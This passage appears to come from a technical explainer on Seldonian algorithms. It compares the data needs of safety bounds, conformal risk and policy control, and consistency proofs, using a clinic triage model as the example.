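Greater confidence requires relatively little extra data because the formula depends only on the logarithm of δ. If the clinic tightened δ from 5% to 0.1%, a fiftyfold reduction in the permitted failure rate, it would need only 2.3 times as many cases. The margin has a larger effect because the formula squares it, so halving the margin requires four times as many cases.

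A clinic that is short of data therefore gains little by accepting more risk of failure. Raising δ from 5% to 10% would reduce the number of cases needed by 23%. Raising the limit on the miss rate from 10% to 12% would double Model B's margin and reduce the number of cases needed from 3,745 to 936, but it would also make Model D acceptable.

### Bounds that must hold for every distribution

Hoeffding's formula uses the range of the scores but not their variance, so its allowance has to be large enough for the most variable scores in that range. For yes-or-no outcomes, scores vary most when a model misses half of all cases, and much less when it is near the clinic's 10% limit.

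The actual failure rate can therefore be far below δ. With 700 cases, a model passes Hoeffding's test only if it misses at most 37. If its true miss rate were just over 10%, it would pass in about one sample in 200,000, whereas the clinic would have accepted one in 20.

The gap is widest for rare harms. Take the tumour classifier that may label at most 0.1% of malignant tumours benign, and suppose that it makes no such error in the test. Hoeffding's bound then requires

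m ≥ ln(20) / (2 × 0.001²) ≈ 1.5 million

malignant tumours. The exact binomial calculation asks how likely a classifier at the limit would be to get through m cases without an error. That probability is 0.999^m, and it falls to 5% at 2,995 cases. Both bounds give the full 95% guarantee, but one needs 500 times as much data.

Even 3,000 cases may not be enough for a good classifier to pass, because the test allows no errors. A classifier with an error rate of 0.05%, half the limit, has only a 22% chance of making no errors on 2,995 cases. If the test allowed one error, it would need about 4,740 cases.

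### Data that the test cannot use

The sample-size rule counts only the cases in D₂ that are relevant to the constraint. If 60% of the data goes to the test, 3,745 urgent test cases require about 6,240 urgent cases in total. If one patient in ten is urgent, the clinic needs some 62,000 patient records. Splitting the data multiplies the number of records needed by about 1.7, and the rarity of urgent cases multiplies it by another ten.

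Constraints on subgroups have the same effect. A clinic that wants to limit the miss rate among patients over 80 can test whether it meets that limit only on urgent cases in that age group, however many other records it holds.

### Several constraints and one δ

Several constraints that must hold at once have to share a single δ. With k constraints, ln(1/δ) in the sample-size rule becomes ln(k/δ). At a joint δ of 5%, ten constraints therefore need about 1.8 times as many cases as one.

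*Certify, Report, or Refuse* (2026), which certifies policies for clinical actions, divides its error budget among all the tests of all the policies it considers. One test checks how often a policy's set of possible labels includes the right one. The others check whether harmful actions in severe cases stay within a limit, both overall and within each patient group. With 20 policies and three patient groups, a 5% budget would be split among 100 tests, giving each a failure probability of 0.05%. Under Hoeffding's inequality, each test would then need about 2.5 times as many cases as a single test at 5%.

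The larger share of the extra data is needed because a candidate has to pass every test. If a model has a 90% chance of passing each of ten independent tests, it passes all ten in 35% of samples.

### Intervals combined by worst-case arithmetic

Bounding each part of a formula separately, as Giguere's interface does, also requires more data. Suppose the clinic knows the miss rates for men and women to within two percentage points each. In the worst case, one rate is at the top of its interval and the other is at the bottom, so the allowance for the gap is four points. But the two errors are independent and rarely reach opposite extremes together. A bound computed directly on the difference needs an allowance of only about √(2² + 2²), or 2.8 points. Because the allowance shrinks with the square root of the amount of data, the worst-case method needs about twice as much data to reach the same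 allowance.

The regression algorithm by Thomas and colleagues avoids this problem by pairing men with women, which gives direct estimates of the difference. Such estimates aren't available for some constraints, such as the "80% rule" from US employment law, which requires one group's selection rate to be at least 80% of another's. For this rule, Thomas and colleagues bound the two rates separately and then combine the intervals. If a model selects 50% of one group and 45% of the other, the observed ratio is 90%. But if each rate is uncertain by three percentage points, the ratio could be as low as 42/53, or about 79%, so the model fails.

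Worst-case arithmetic also loses information when a quantity appears twice in a formula. If x lies between 4% and 7%, interval arithmetic puts x − x between −3 and +3 percentage points, although the true value is always zero. Users can sometimes get by with less data by rewriting a constraint so that each quantity appears once.

### Judging a new policy from an old policy's data

The clinic can run a new triage model on old records and count its errors. This doesn't work for a treatment policy, because the records show only what happened under the treatments that patients actually received. Importance sampling gets round this by giving more weight to records in which the old policy happened to act as the new one would. The weight of a record is the product, over all its decisions, of

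(probability of the action under the new policy) / (probability under the old policy)

The weighted average is correct on average, but it can vary widely from sample to sample. Suppose a treatment involves ten yes-or-no decisions. The old policy chooses "yes" half the time and the new one 90% of the time. Each "yes" multiplies a record's weight by 1.8 and each "no" by 0.2. A record with five of each has a weight of 0.006 and barely affects the estimate. A record with ten yeses has a weight of 357, but only one record in 1,024 has ten, so the estimate depends on a handful of records.

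For scores with a range b, Hoeffding's rule becomes

m ≥ b² ln(1/δ) / (2 × margin²)

Here b is 357, so a margin of 0.05 requires about 76 million records instead of 600. With 20 decisions, the largest weight would be about 127,000.

In *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, Thomas and colleagues reduce the amount of data needed by capping every weighted score at a threshold c, which they choose using a twentieth of the data used for the bound. Higher scores are better here, so the algorithm needs a lower bound on performance. Capping can only lower the average, so the bound remains valid, and its allowance depends on c instead of the largest possible weight. However, the method gives the new policy no credit for the part of any score above c.

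### Tighter bounds with the full guarantee

Much of Hoeffding's cost is avoidable. An empirical Bernstein bound estimates the variance V from the sample, and one common version for scores between 0 and 1 is

U = ḡ + √( 2V ln(2/δ) / m ) + 7 ln(2/δ) / (3(m − 1))

The square-root term shrinks when the scores vary little. The last term accounts for having to estimate the variance, and it can make the bound worse than Hoeffding's on small samples. For the tumour classifier with no observed errors, V is zero and the bound requires about 8,600 cases, compared with 1.5 million for Hoeffding's. Thomas and colleagues suggested a bound of this kind as an improvement to their own classification algorithm.

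Still tighter bounds come from an idea in Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2020), *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting*. A statistician tries to rule out a proposed value for an average by betting against it repeatedly, and winning a lot of money is evidence that the value is wrong.

In the clinic's case, the proposed value is a miss rate of 10%. The statistician starts with a stake of 1. Each time the model catches an urgent case, the stake grows by a factor of 0.92/0.90, or about 1.022. Each time the model misses one, the stake shrinks by a factor of 0.08/0.10, or 0.8. If the true miss rate is 10%, the bet is fair, because

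0.90 × (0.92/0.90) + 0.10 × (0.08/0.10) = 1

If the true miss rate is above 10%, the bet loses money on average. A player in a fair or losing game has at most a 1 in 20 chance of turning 1 into 20, so a stake that reaches 20 shows with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below 10%. If the clinic is testing Model B, the stake has about an even chance of reaching 20 within 1,265 cases.

These bets are ideal for a model that misses 8%, but the clinic doesn't know the true rate. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas adjust the bets as observations arrive, which requires somewhat more data. They play one such game for every possible value of the average and keep the values whose games have not raised the stake to 1/δ. The largest value kept is the upper bound. The method works for any scores within a known range, and in their simulations it gives much narrower intervals than Hoeffding's inequality or empirical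 Bernstein bounds.

*On the near-optimality of betting confidence sets for bounded means* (2023) notes that the intervals have a practical drawback because they have no closed formula and must be computed numerically. *Towards Practical Mean Bounds for Small Samples* (2021) gives different bounds, which keep the full guarantee and are never looser than Hoeffding's.

The table compares the test cases that the clinic needs for roughly even odds of passing, with δ at 5%.

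| Bound | Model A | Model B | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding | 600 | 3,745 | Full |
| Empirical Bernstein | 410 | 2,130 | Full |
| Betting, with ideal bets | 180 | 1,265 | Full |
| Exact binomial | 80 | 610 | Full, for yes-or-no outcomes only |
| Student's t | 50 | 500 | Approximate |

For yes-or-no outcomes, the exact binomial test is essentially the most powerful test with a full guarantee, so distinguishing Model B from an unacceptable model inherently takes about 610 cases. Hoeffding's bound requires about 3,100 more because it is more general.

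### Approximate guarantees

A bootstrap bound estimates the distribution of the average from the data, instead of assuming a normal distribution as the t-bound does. It draws thousands of new samples from the existing records, with replacement, and computes the average of each. Neither method guarantees that the failure rate stays below δ. With 53 urgent cases, for example, a model whose miss rate is just over 10% passes the t-test in about 9% of samples, almost twice what the clinic allowed.

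In the résumé example of Thomas and colleagues, the algorithm needed about 300,000 applicants to return a solution more often than not with Hoeffding's inequality, but only about 10,000 with the t-test. They argue that doctors and scientists already rely on approximations like the t-test, even in high-risk medical research. But they want designers to state which false assumptions an algorithm makes, and they object to calling an algorithm Seldonian on the condition that users apply it only where its assumptions hold.

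An approximate bound can be too cautious or too risky, depending on the data. In the policy work, Thomas and colleagues computed 95% lower bounds from artificial data with a long upper tail, like that of importance-weighted scores. Their exact bound made no errors in 100,000 trials. The t-bound was also too cautious on small samples, but its error rate approached the permitted 5% as the sample grew. The bootstrap's error rate was about 5% at all sample sizes. On other distributions, the t-bound can fail more often than permitted. *Towards Practical Mean Bounds for Small Samples* finds that it lacks its nominal guarantee on small samples even from a uniform distribution.

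Both methods are particularly unreliable when harms are rare. If the tumour classifier makes no errors in the test, the sample standard deviation is zero, so the t-bound adds no allowance. The classifier passes whether the test contained 3,000 tumours or ten. Resampling doesn't help, because every new sample also contains no errors. A classifier with an error rate of 1%, ten times the limit, would make no errors in 37% of samples of 100 cases, and would pass each time.

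For yes-or-no outcomes, there is little reason to accept this risk, since the exact test needs only about a fifth more data for Model B. Approximations are more useful for long sequences of decisions, where exact bounds may be unattainable. *Bootstrapping with Models* (2016) goes further, with methods that learn a model of the environment from the data and use it to estimate how a new policy would perform. These methods need less data but give up strict guarantees.

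Thomas and colleagues also mention a much weaker standard that reverses the burden of proof. Under it, an algorithm could return any solution unless someone could use its data to show, with high confidence, that the solution is unsafe. With very few records, nobody could show this, so the algorithm could return almost any solution. Thomas and colleagues prefer quasi-Seldonian algorithms as a compromise.

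### Controlling the average risk

Another way to save data is to change what the method guarantees. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022) do this in *Conformal Risk Control*, which adjusts an already trained model. The method requires a setting λ. Raising λ must make the model more cautious and must never increase the loss. Many triage models have such a setting, because they send patients whose urgency score is above a threshold straight to a doctor. Lowering the threshold sends more patients through, so it can never increase the number of urgent cases missed.

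Given n past cases, a target α and a largest possible loss B, the method picks the least cautious setting that satisfies

(n / (n + 1)) × (average loss on the n cases) + B / (n + 1) ≤ α

The second term assigns the next, unseen case the largest possible loss, which is enough to keep its expected loss at most α. If we knew all n + 1 losses, we could choose the setting so that their average is at most α. The next case is equally likely to be any of the n + 1, so its expected loss would also be at most α. The real method uses the largest possible loss for the next case, so its setting is at least as cautious, and a more cautious setting never increases the loss.

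Angelopoulos and colleagues also prove a limit on how cautious the method can be. If the cases are independent and the losses are non-negative and don't jump at any setting fixed in advance, the expected loss is at least

α − 2B / (n + 1)

With 700 urgent cases and a 10% target, the clinic's expected miss rate would lie between 9.7% and 10%. Unlike consistency, this result limits how far the expected miss rate can fall below the target at every sample size.

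In one experiment, the task was to mark the pixels in medical images that belong to gut polyps, missing at most 10% of those pixels on average. With 1,000 calibration images, the average miss rate over 1,000 random splits of the data was 9.87%.

The method achieves this by controlling only the average miss rate over possible data sets. With 700 urgent cases, it lets the clinic choose a threshold that misses 69 of them, whereas the exact binomial test allows 56 and Hoeffding's bound 37. The true miss rate at the chosen threshold averages 10%, but it exceeds 10% at about 48% of clinics, usually by about one percentage point. A Seldonian algorithm with δ at 5% could exceed the limit at no more than 5% of clinics. Controlling the average may be right if the clinic cares about the total number of missed emergencies across many sites, but not if a regulator will check each site against the 10%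 limit.

The method never returns NSF. If no other setting qualifies, it uses the most cautious one, which is assumed to be safe. At the clinic, that setting could send every patient straight to a doctor, which would miss no urgent cases but would not sort patients by urgency.

If the loss can rise as λ increases, the guarantee may fail completely. Angelopoulos and colleagues construct examples in which the expected loss is almost as large as B. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) analyses an example of this kind and finds that the method still controls the risk if n is large enough relative to the logarithm of the number of settings it searches. Searching more settings therefore requires more data, but the requirement grows only logarithmically, much as it does when δ is divided among many tests.

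Even when the loss meets the method's requirements, conformal risk control keeps the average risk below the target. Bai and Ramdas (2026) show how to get closer to the target in *A uniform improvement to conformal risk control via a generalization of e-closure*. In an image-labelling task with a 15% target and 50 calibration cases, the original method's average risk was 14.21%. Their version raised this to 14.95%, which cut the average number of labels returned per image from 10.77 to 8.92.

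### Regulating a policy instead of refusing it

A safety test either accepts a policy or refuses it, so a policy that is slightly too risky counts for nothing. *Conformal Policy Control* instead limits how far a new policy may depart from one that is already safe. The limited policy chooses each action a in situation x with a probability proportional to

min( π(a | x), β × π₀(a | x) )

where π is the new policy, π₀ the safe one and β a number that the method has to choose. Suppose the safe policy picks each of two treatments half the time, while the new one picks the first 90% of the time. At β = 0.2, the result is the safe policy. At β = 0.4 it picks the first treatment two-thirds of the time, and at β = 1.8 it is the new policy.

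The method uses importance weights to estimate the risk for each β from the safe policy's records. It starts with small values of β and stops when the estimate plus an allowance for the next case exceeds the target α. Small values of β keep the weights small, so the estimates are most reliable for policies close to the safe one. When data are scarce, the user may therefore get a modest change in policy where a safety test would have returned NSF.

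As in conformal risk control, the guarantee covers only the average risk. It also depends on how stable the choice of β is:

expected loss ≤ α + max(α, B − α) × ε

Here ε measures the relative change in β if one record were different. With α at 10%, B at 1 and ε at 0.02, the limit on the expected loss is 11.8%. The theorem also assumes exact weights, which take too much computation to be practical, so the experiments use estimates.

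In one of these experiments, a policy designed sequences of symbols as a stand-in for biological molecules. Without a limit on infeasible sequences, more than 80% of its proposals were soon infeasible. Moderate limits slightly improved the final designs, probably because the policy wasted fewer attempts. Very strict limits did not improve the designs.

The method also requires a starting policy whose risk is already at most α. The clinic's nurses miss 15% of urgent cases, so their routine would not qualify under a 10% limit, and mixing it with a new policy would have no guarantee.

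## How is it proved that the method eventually returns a solution?

An algorithm is consistent if its chance of returning a safe solution approaches 1 as the amount of data grows, even though a cautious safety test can need a lot of data. In *Offline Contextual Bandits with High Probability Fairness Guarantees* (2019), Metevier, Giguere and colleagues proved that their algorithm RobinHood has this property. RobinHood looks for a policy with a high average reward. For a loan, the reward is 1 when the customer repays and −1 when the customer defaults.

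Metevier and colleagues consider consistency particularly hard to combine with the safety guarantee. Candidate selection has to aim for a high reward while predicting how the candidate will do in a test on other data. Their consistency proof (Theorem 2) follows the order of the algorithm, showing first that selection eventually chooses a candidate that is safe by a margin, and then that such a candidate passes the test.

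### How RobinHood scores a solution

During candidate selection, RobinHood uses D₁ to compute Û(θ), a prediction of the upper bound that the safety test will later compute from D₂. It also computes r̂(θ), an estimate of the solution's true average reward r(θ). The score is

score(θ) = r̂(θ), if Û(θ) ≤ −ξ

score(θ) = r_min − max(0, Û(θ)), otherwise

Here ξ is a small positive constant that the designer picks in advance, and r_min is the lowest estimated reward of any solution. As in the regression algorithm, the method ranks solutions predicted to fail below all others and selects the solution with the highest score as the candidate.

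Suppose the clinic measures reward by the money a model saves, in thousands of dollars a year, and sets ξ at 0.01, or one percentage point. The proof treats r_min as lower than the reward of any solution, so take it to be 0. With enough data Û(θ) is almost equal to g(θ), and the scores settle near these values:

| Model | g(θ) | Savings | Score in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.05 | 20 | 20 |
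| B | −0.02 | 30 | 30 |
| C | 0 | 35 | 0 |
| D | +0.02 | 40 | −0.02 |

Model D saves the most and scores the lowest. The candidate is Model B, which has a margin of two points and will pass the test once D₂ is large enough.

### The five assumptions

One of the paper's NeurIPS 2019 referees found no error in the theorem but had trouble seeing why it needed each assumption. The table lists each one's purpose.

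| Assumption | What it requires | What the proof uses it for |
|---|---|---|
| Smoothness | The solutions fall into regions that one can number 1, 2, 3 and so on, and within a region similar solutions have similar scores | Extending convergence from selected solutions to all solutions |
| Continuity | g varies continuously with its ingredients, such as each group's approval rate | Turning good estimates of the ingredients into a good estimate of g |
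| Margin | Some solution θ* has g(θ*) ≤ −ε, where ε is larger than ξ | Ensuring that selection has something to accept |
| Convergent reward | r̂(θ) approaches r(θ) for every solution | Ensuring that θ* ends up with a good score |
| Shrinking intervals | The confidence intervals for the ingredients of g close in on the true values | Making the upper bounds approach g |

Most of these conditions are easy to meet. Sums, products, maximums and absolute values are all continuous, and so is division if the denominator stays above zero. Hoeffding's intervals always shrink to the true value, and the t-test's do if the standard deviation is finite. The t-test's guarantee requires normally distributed averages, but its intervals converge without them, so an algorithm that is only approximately safe can still be exactly consistent.

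The margin assumption is restrictive because it requires the fair solution to have a margin larger than ξ. The referee called the assumption "very strong", objecting that it presupposes a fair solution, but presupposing one adds no restriction because consistency only concerns problems that have an acceptable solution.

For some constraints we can confirm this assumption without any data. Another referee pointed out that a policy that decides at random treats all groups alike. If a bank allows approval rates for men and women to differ by ten percentage points, approving applicants by lottery produces no difference, which leaves a margin of ten points. The assumption then holds for any ξ below 0.10.

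### The steps of the proof

The proof first shows that the predicted bounds converge. By the law of large numbers, an average over many independent records converges to the true average. The allowance that RobinHood adds to this average shrinks to zero, even after doubling, so the intervals close in on the true values of the quantities used to compute g. Because g is continuous in those quantities, Û(θ) converges "almost surely" (with probability 1) to g(θ) for each solution θ as the records accumulate.

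The good solution θ* has a true g below −ξ, so once the sample is large enough, Û(θ*) also stays below −ξ. From then on, the score of θ* is its estimated reward, which converges to r(θ*).

Solutions with g(θ) > −ξ/2 could be a problem. They include every unsafe solution and the safe ones whose margin is less than ξ/2. For each of them, Û(θ) eventually stays above −ξ, so the solution's score falls to about r_min or lower. Since r(θ*) is higher than r_min, θ* has a higher score.

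To show that the candidate isn't one of these unsafe solutions, the proof needs all their scores to converge together, because the algorithm could choose a single unsafe solution whose score still looks good. Metevier and colleagues derive this from smoothness by choosing a countable set of solutions such that every other solution is close to one in the set. But a countable set can be infinite, and even if each of infinitely many scores converges, some may still be far from their limits at every sample size. The step is sound if a finite set is enough for any given degree of closeness.

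The candidate θc therefore eventually satisfies g(θc) ≤ −ξ/2. It need not be θ*, since another safe solution may score higher, and whether it is the best safe solution is a separate question. In the safety test, the bound U that the algorithm computes from D₂ approaches g(θc). Because g(θc) is below zero by a fixed margin, the probability that U ≤ 0, and so that the algorithm returns the candidate, approaches 1.

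The proof doesn't establish the scores of solutions with margins between ξ/2 and ξ. If a solution's margin were exactly ξ, Û could keep crossing the threshold, and the solution's score would keep switching between the two formulas. This doesn't matter, because with enough data any of these solutions would pass the test.

The theorem also assumes that the search finds the solution with the highest score. RobinHood uses a black-box search, which tries out solutions and compares their scores, and *Group-Sensitive Offline Contextual Bandits* (2025) observes that this makes RobinHood hard to apply to large, high-dimensional data. But the search doesn't have to find the best solution, because any solution with Û(θ) ≤ −ξ will eventually pass the test. Consistency fails only if the search keeps missing all of these solutions.

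### Why selection has to be stricter than the test

The most useful acceptable solution often lies exactly at the limit, which is a problem if selection only requires Û(θ) ≤ 0, as the test does.

Suppose the clinic chooses a threshold urgency score, above which patients go straight to a doctor, instead of choosing among four models. A higher threshold saves money but misses more urgent cases. Without ξ, selection raises the threshold until Û is exactly zero. As the data grow, the allowance in Û shrinks and the candidate moves closer to the 10% limit. The allowance in the safety test shrinks at the same rate, so the test never gets easier to pass.

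If selection and the test both use the t-bound with δ at 5%, and selection does not double its allowance, the candidate passes the test about half the time. Doubling the allowance raises this to about 85% when 40% of the data is in D₁. These rates are the same for a thousand urgent cases as for a billion, so even with doubling, the return rate would level off at about 85% and the algorithm would not be consistent.

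A fixed ξ solves the problem because it stays the same size while the test's allowance shrinks to zero. With ξ at one percentage point, the candidate's true miss rate approaches 9% instead of 10%. The candidate then passes about 96% of the time with 700 urgent cases in D₂ and more than 99.9% of the time with 10,000.

### Choosing ξ without knowing the margin

The theorem applies only if some solution has a margin larger than ξ, but the designer fixes ξ before seeing the data, and nobody knows the true margins. If Model B were the clinic's only acceptable model and ξ were three percentage points, the theorem would not apply. RobinHood might still return Model B, but every solution with Û between −ξ and 0 would get the same score, r_min, so the search would not favor larger margins within that range.

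A very small ξ covers more problems but slows convergence. In the threshold example, the clinic would need about 3,000 urgent cases in D₂ to reach a 99% pass rate if ξ is one percentage point, and about 360,000 if ξ is a tenth of a percentage point.

A designer could instead let ξ shrink as the data grow, as long as it shrinks more slowly than the allowances. For a finite list of models, selection would then eventually accept any model with a positive margin, and the candidate's chance of passing would still approach 1.

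### The later theorems for ELF and THEIA

Weber and colleagues adapted the proof in 2022 for ELF, their algorithm for decisions with delayed effects. ELF trains a classifier, so it minimises prediction error where RobinHood maximises reward. Its constraint also has a simpler form:

g(θ) = τ − E[I | group]

Here I is a person's later outcome, such as their savings rate two years after a loan decision, and τ is the lowest acceptable average for the group. Because g depends on a single average, the law of large numbers applies to it directly, and the proof does not need the continuity assumption.

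ELF estimates that average by importance sampling, which Weber and colleagues say requires two conditions. The effect of a decision must not depend on which model made it, and the old classifier must have had some chance of making every prediction that the new one might make. If the old classifier never predicted that a certain kind of applicant would repay, the data contain no record of what happens when such applicants are predicted to repay. A NeurIPS referee had noticed that the RobinHood paper did not mention the second condition.

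Weber and colleagues describe the margin assumption as mild, since a solution can satisfy it and still be arbitrarily close to the limit. That is true only if the designer has chosen a small enough ξ. The assumption can also be demanding when τ is the group's average under the current classifier, because keeping that classifier gives a margin of about zero. The theorem then requires a new classifier that is better by more than ξ.

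ELF's selection step accepts a model when the predicted bound is at most −ξ/4, and it gives every other model a cost of

ℓ_max + U⁺(θ)

where ℓ_max is the largest error of any model on D₁ and U⁺ is the predicted bound. Unlike RobinHood's penalty, this cost keeps falling when the bound goes below zero. If no model reaches −ξ/4, selection therefore chooses the one with the lowest bound, which in the long run is the one with the largest margin. With a single constraint, ELF can thus find an acceptable model even when every margin is too small for the theorem to apply.

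The published proof makes a small error here by assuming that every model with a margin below ξ/2 eventually receives the penalised cost. A model whose margin is between ξ/4 and ξ/2 meets the selection threshold and keeps its ordinary cost. The conclusion still holds because these models are safe and would pass the test. Moving the dividing line closer to the limit repairs the argument, provided that θ* is not the least accurate model.

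*Beyond Prediction* (Weber, Metevier and colleagues, 2025) proves the same result for THEIA, an algorithm that limits any measurable side effect of a model's predictions. One of its examples is a social media platform that wants more engagement without increasing political polarisation. Lower values of the side effect are better here, so the constraint becomes g(θ) = E[R | group] − τ, where R measures the side effect. Otherwise the proof is nearly identical to the one for ELF, including the misplaced dividing line. THEIA's theorem lists four assumptions instead of eight, but it is no more general, because the conditions for importance sampling appear in a separate list.

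### What the limit leaves open

None of these theorems includes a bound on the number of records needed to return a solution. Any consistent Seldonian algorithm could be changed to return NSF until it has 10^100 records, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. No clinic would ever receive a model from the changed algorithm. It would still meet the safety guarantee, because NSF counts as safe, and it would still be consistent, because a limit does not depend on what happens below any fixed sample size.

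According to the abstract of *Beyond Prediction*, THEIA will identify a solution, if one exists, "given sufficient data". A user who receives NSF cannot tell from the theorem whether the data were insufficient or no solution exists. A NeurIPS referee of the RobinHood paper wrote that it leaves open exactly how many records the method needs (its sample complexity), but that, judging by the experiments, the number is probably similar to that for other methods.

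Algorithms that behave alike in the limit can need very different amounts of data, and a consistency proof would not reveal the difference. In one experiment in the 2017 draft by Thomas and colleagues, an algorithm with the full guarantee needed about 500,000 training points before it returned a solution more often than not, while its quasi-Seldonian version needed about 1,500.

For a short list of models, we can get an actual number by replacing each limit in the proof with Hoeffding's inequality. Suppose the clinic keeps ξ at one percentage point and puts 40% of its urgent cases in D₁. It needs Model A to look at most one point worse on D₁ than it really is, and each of the other three models to look at most one point better. All four conditions hold with probability at least 95% if D₁ contains

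ln(4 / 0.05) / (2 × 0.01²) ≈ 21,900

urgent cases. Selection then accepts Model A, and any model it accepts has a true margin of at least twice the test's allowance. Such a model passes the test with probability at least 95%. About 55,000 urgent cases in total are therefore enough to give the clinic at least a 90% chance of receiving a safe model.

This is a cautious estimate, and the true requirement is lower. It also assumes that some model on the list has a margin of at least 3.4 points, which the clinic cannot know in advance. No fixed amount of data is enough for every problem, because the requirement grows without limit as the margin approaches zero.

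The best defence of consistency is that it is a minimum requirement. If an algorithm is not consistent, there is some problem with an acceptable solution on which its chance of success never approaches 1, however much data the user collects. Trying to prove consistency can also expose a design flaw that experiments would miss. In the threshold example, an algorithm without ξ would return a model in about 85% of runs with 700 test cases. That looks promising, and only the mathematics shows that the rate would never improve.

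An algorithm that lacks consistency may still be worth using, depending on how it falls short. If its return rate stays at zero on problems that have good solutions, it is useless for those problems. But a clinic with 700 urgent cases for testing would reasonably prefer an algorithm whose return rate levels off at 85% to a consistent one that needs a million cases before it returns anything.

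## When does a method keep abstaining however much data it gets?

An algorithm can keep returning No Solution Found (NSF) however much data it gets, even though an acceptable model exists. This happens when one of the conditions behind the consistency proofs fails, and the user sees the same NSF whichever condition it was. A clinic that receives NSF will naturally assume that it needs more records, but this is only sometimes true.

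### A model exactly at the limit

Suppose Model C, which misses exactly 10% of urgent cases, is the only model available. It is acceptable, so a consistent algorithm must return it almost every time once the clinic has enough records. No Seldonian algorithm can do this. With δ at 5%, a Seldonian algorithm returns Model C in at most 5% of runs, however many records the clinic has.

To see why, imagine a second population identical to the first, except that one in every 100 million urgent cases that Model C would catch has been replaced by a case that it misses. Model C's miss rate there is slightly above 10%, which makes it unsafe, so the algorithm may return it in at most 5% of runs. But a sample of 10,000 urgent cases has at least a 99.99% chance of containing none of the replacements, and it is then indistinguishable from a sample of the first population. The algorithm can therefore return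 Model C in at most 5.01% of runs on the first population. Making the replacements rarer brings this limit as close to 5% as one likes, and the same argument works for a sample of any size.

For example, the exact binomial test passes Model C in about 4% of samples with 700 urgent cases, and would still pass it in no more than 5% with 700 million.

The consistency theorems therefore have to assume a positive margin ξ, although designers can argue about how large it should be. Taken literally, the definition of consistency includes problems like this one, so no algorithm that guarantees safety for every population can satisfy the definition on every problem.

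The argument depends on the second population being possible. If the clinic knew that Model C misses either exactly 10% or exactly 12%, a test could tell the two apart and the return rate would approach 1, but clinics rarely have such knowledge.

Models without a margin are common when the constraint is "no worse than the current system". Weber and colleagues tested THEIA by predicting which young people leaving foster care would find a job, assuming that the prediction affects how much financial aid each person receives. A new model had to leave each of two racial groups no worse off than the current model did. A number α between 0 and 1 set how strongly the outcome depended on the prediction. Under their formula, if a new model predicts a job for ten percentage points more of a group than the current model does, its margin for that group is 0.1α.

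Given enough data, THEIA returned models at every α above zero, but less often as α approached zero. Weber and colleagues attribute this to noise, which makes small effects hard to detect. The difficulty is different at α = 0, where predictions change nothing. Every model is then exactly as good as the current one, so none could do harm, but no valid test could confirm this.

### Which claims data can confirm

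*The Topology of Statistical Verifiability* (Genin and Kelly, 2017) gives a general criterion. It defines a hypothesis as verifiable if there is a series of tests, one for each sample size, that meets two conditions: the chance of confirming the hypothesis is at most α at every sample size if it is false, and tends to 1 as the sample grows if it is true. For the hypothesis "this model is acceptable", with α equal to δ, the first condition is the safety guarantee and the second is consistency.

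Under mild technical conditions, they prove that a hypothesis is verifiable exactly when it is "open", meaning that whenever it is true of a population, it is also true of every population close enough to that one. Roughly, two populations are close if anything one could observe has nearly the same probability in both.

"The miss rate is below 10%" is open. If the rate is 9.9% in one population, it is still below 10% in any population that is similar enough. "The miss rate is at most 10%" is not open, because a population in which the rate is exactly 10% has neighbours in which it is slightly higher. In Genin and Kelly's example, data can refute the hypothesis that a coin is perfectly fair but cannot verify it, because a coin with a tiny bias produces almost the same tosses. The same asymmetry occurs outside statistics. Someone watching a computer program can verify that it halts, but not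 that it will run forever.

The criterion settles whether any method could succeed on a given hypothesis. A particular algorithm may still fail on a hypothesis that is verifiable.

### A search that keeps choosing memorised answers

Suppose the clinic records each patient's exact arrival time as a fraction of the day, arrivals are spread evenly, and arrival time is unrelated to urgency. A memorising rule sends patients straight to a doctor only if they arrive during one of a finite number of intervals. The intervals' endpoints are rational numbers, and together the intervals cover at most a tenth of the day. Such a rule therefore misses at least 90% of urgent cases.

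If the algorithm can choose among all these rules and Model A, which misses 5% of urgent cases, it selects the one that sorts the most patients correctly among those predicted to pass the safety test. If D₁ contains 175 urgent cases, some rule has an interval around each of those arrivals and around no others. The intervals can average up to 49 seconds. This rule sorts every patient in D₁ correctly, while Model A misses about nine of the urgent ones. With the t-bound, the rule also easily passes the predicted test. The algorithm therefore selects it over Model A, but the rule fails the safety test on D₂, and the clinic receives NSF.

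More data does not help. With a million urgent cases in D₁, the intervals can average no more than about 9 milliseconds, but some rule still fits every arrival. The guarantee holds because the chosen rule fails on fresh data each time, but the algorithm never tests Model A, which would have passed.

This example meets all five assumptions of RobinHood's consistency theorem. Model A has a margin of five points. For any single rule, the estimated miss rate and reward converge to their true values, and the confidence intervals shrink. The smoothness assumption allows infinitely many regions and covering points, as long as they are countable. The memorising rules are countable because each is a finite list of fractions, so each rule can be its own region and the assumption holds trivially.

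The theorem's conclusion is nevertheless false here, so the theorem needs a stronger assumption. Its proof infers that all the scores converge together because each one converges, and this inference can fail for an infinite list. Enough data will expose any given memorising rule, but at every sample size other memorising rules still look perfect.

The proof of the THEIA theorem, in the appendix of *Beyond Prediction*, contains the same step. If the side effect we want to limit is urgent patients having to wait, the memorising rules are a counterexample to that theorem too.

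One of the two standard repairs is to require that the number of covering points is finite and that close models have similar estimates on every data set, however large. Logistic regression meets both requirements if it outputs probabilities and its inputs and weights stay within fixed ranges.

The other repair is to assume a uniform law of large numbers, under which the largest estimation error over all the models shrinks to zero. This can hold even for infinitely many models. Suppose the clinic chooses a cutoff on a single urgency score. By the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, with about 18,400 urgent cases there is a 95% probability that every cutoff's observed miss rate is within one percentage point of its true rate. Memorising rules would also satisfy a uniform law if each were limited to 20 intervals, because 20 short intervals cannot fit thousands of scattered arrivals.

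A neural network of fixed size has similarly limited capacity, so the repaired theorem can apply to it. But a network with far more weights than the clinic has records may be able to memorise them all, and the clinic would then need many more records to reach the limit. If the clinic moved to a larger network every time it collected more data, it might never reach the limit.

### Actions that the records never show

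A policy can be safe even if nothing in the records shows it. Suppose the clinic considers giving a drug to patients over 80, who are a fifth of its patients. No doctor there has ever given it to anyone that age. The records would look the same whether the drug is harmless or dangerous for these patients, because the difference appears only when someone over 80 takes it. If the drug is dangerous, a valid algorithm returns the policy in at most 5% of runs. Since the records look the same, the algorithm also returns it in at most 5% of runs if the drug is harmless, however many records the clinic has.

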